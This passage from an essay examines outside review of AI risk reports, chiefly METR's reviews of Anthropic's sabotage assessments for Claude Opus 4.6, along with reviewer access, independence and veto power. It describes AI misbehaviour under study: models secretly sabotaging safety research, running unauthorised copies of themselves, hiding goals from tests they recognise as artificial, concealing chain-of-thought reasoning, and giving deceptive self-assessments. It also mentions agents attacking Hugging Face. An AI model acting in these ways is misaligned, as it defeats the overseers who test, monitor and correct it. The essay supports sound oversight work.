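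The first condition matters because an AI can be good at one task and bad at another that looks similar. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on many tasks. But on one task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't. An AI that forecasts elections well could likewise be unreliable at forecasting catastrophes.

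A rule that triggers regulation when AI forecasts pass some level, as Abaluck proposes, could meet most of the six conditions. Parliament could name a responsible agency, hear appeals and set out when to abandon the rule. The independent check would be difficult for any forecast about 2050. Authorities don't always insist on such conditions for the products they approve now. Konrad and colleagues mention a review of documents for medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that only 9% of the documents included a study planned in advance to follow the device after release.

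### Reviewers who see what the public can't

The evidence about an AI model often belongs to the company that built it. Anthropic removes text from its public risk reports if it could help people misuse a model or would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Outside reviewers can read the full version and tell the public whether the missing text matters.

The testing organisation METR did this for Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. The report argued that there was very little risk that harmful actions the model took on its own, such as secretly spoiling safety research or running copies of itself without permission, would contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), its reviewers saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal critique of it, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

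Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found these reasons broadly accurate, though one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It thought that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding, except that part of one could have been published with little harm. The hidden text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions, so readers of the public version could assume that the case for safety rested mostly on what they could see.

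METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It was uncertain about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. The model could probably recognise that many of the tests were artificial, and METR knew of some misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of the model's programming work inside the company from 10% to nearly all of it. An inexpensive, reversible precaution like this can be worth taking even when the risk is very low.

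Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6's abilities were limited was a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought it could be made to replace a junior researcher within three months. Five of them had at first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them.

A second review examined this survey more closely, because Anthropic had also used it to argue that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who all chose that answer could each have meant 1% or 45%, so their answers could not show that the risk was "very low". Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use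 it to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly gave the answer that Anthropic counted.

METR still accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had reached the right conclusion for inadequate reasons, and a reviewer who reported only "we agree" would have hidden this.

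Both reviews relied on evidence from after the model's release, which Anthropic didn't have when it decided to release the model. That evidence is also a poor guide to what a model might do before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model couldn't have caught incidents like the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is testing AI models, so it would gain work from deeper access, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

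### Access, independence and freedom to publish

Reviewers with access can find errors that the company has missed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives an example. METR asked whether training had put pressure on what Anthropic's models wrote in their chains of thought, since such pressure could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, which led to changes in parts of the risk report. But METR could interview only one employee before it published, and it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model, so it still relied on Anthropic's word for part of what it reviewed.

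A private answer can also make a reviewer less confident. In the review of Opus 4.6, Anthropic told METR that an experiment suggesting the model was good at sabotage had flaws, and that the true result was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about sabotage, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed flaws.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but didn't use it. METR reworded one minor point in the first review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and the second came out without redactions. Even an unused veto can matter. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, so that an approval triples the odds that a model is safe. If a company could secretly hire three such reviewers and publish a single approval, it would get at least one approval for 99.9% of safe models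 and 66% of unsafe ones. The published approval would then multiply the odds by only about 1.5. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that it was doing the reviews while they were under way, which made it much harder to suppress an unfavorable one unnoticed.

Since then METR has gained more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six people and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

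Anthropic's announcement also lists independence as a requirement and states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. If a reviewer would approve any model for fear of losing a client, his approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it provides no evidence about the model, however much he has seen. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for the work of its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's evaluators may do excellent work, but the firm's business ties to Anthropic will make that harder for outsiders to judge.

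The companies still decide how much access to give. In September, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match Anthropic's commitment. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. Reviewers can reduce the harm from such gaps by publishing a list of what they asked for and didn't get.

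### Taking an AI's word for its own safety

Even an honest company's assessment of its own product has two weaknesses if no outsider reviews it. The people who designed the tests are likely to overlook the same things when they interpret the results, and the company chooses what counts as dangerous. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic changed one of its thresholds for weapons risk from AI that could "significantly help" people make novel weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic then reported that its models might significantly help people make such weapons but did not meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, but someone who heard only that the models were below the threshold would not know that the threshold had changed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust,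 a body that oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of these reports and had not done so.

An AI's assessment of itself is even weaker evidence. A safe model would probably say it was safe, and so would a dangerous one trying to deceive people, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A model could also be sincerely wrong, since its account of its own workings may be no more faithful than its other rationales. When Gulf News asked Claude whether Anthropic's AI could pose a catastrophic risk, Claude answered that it could in principle, that it couldn't fully verify its own inner workings, and that "you shouldn't take my word for it". That was good advice, but it isn't evidence that Claude is safe, because a deceptive model could give the same advice to seem honest.

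An AI's warning about itself can be more useful than a general risk estimate because engineers may be able to test it directly. If an AI reports that it has found a way through a particular barrier, engineers can test that barrier the same day, whether or not they believe anything else it tells them.
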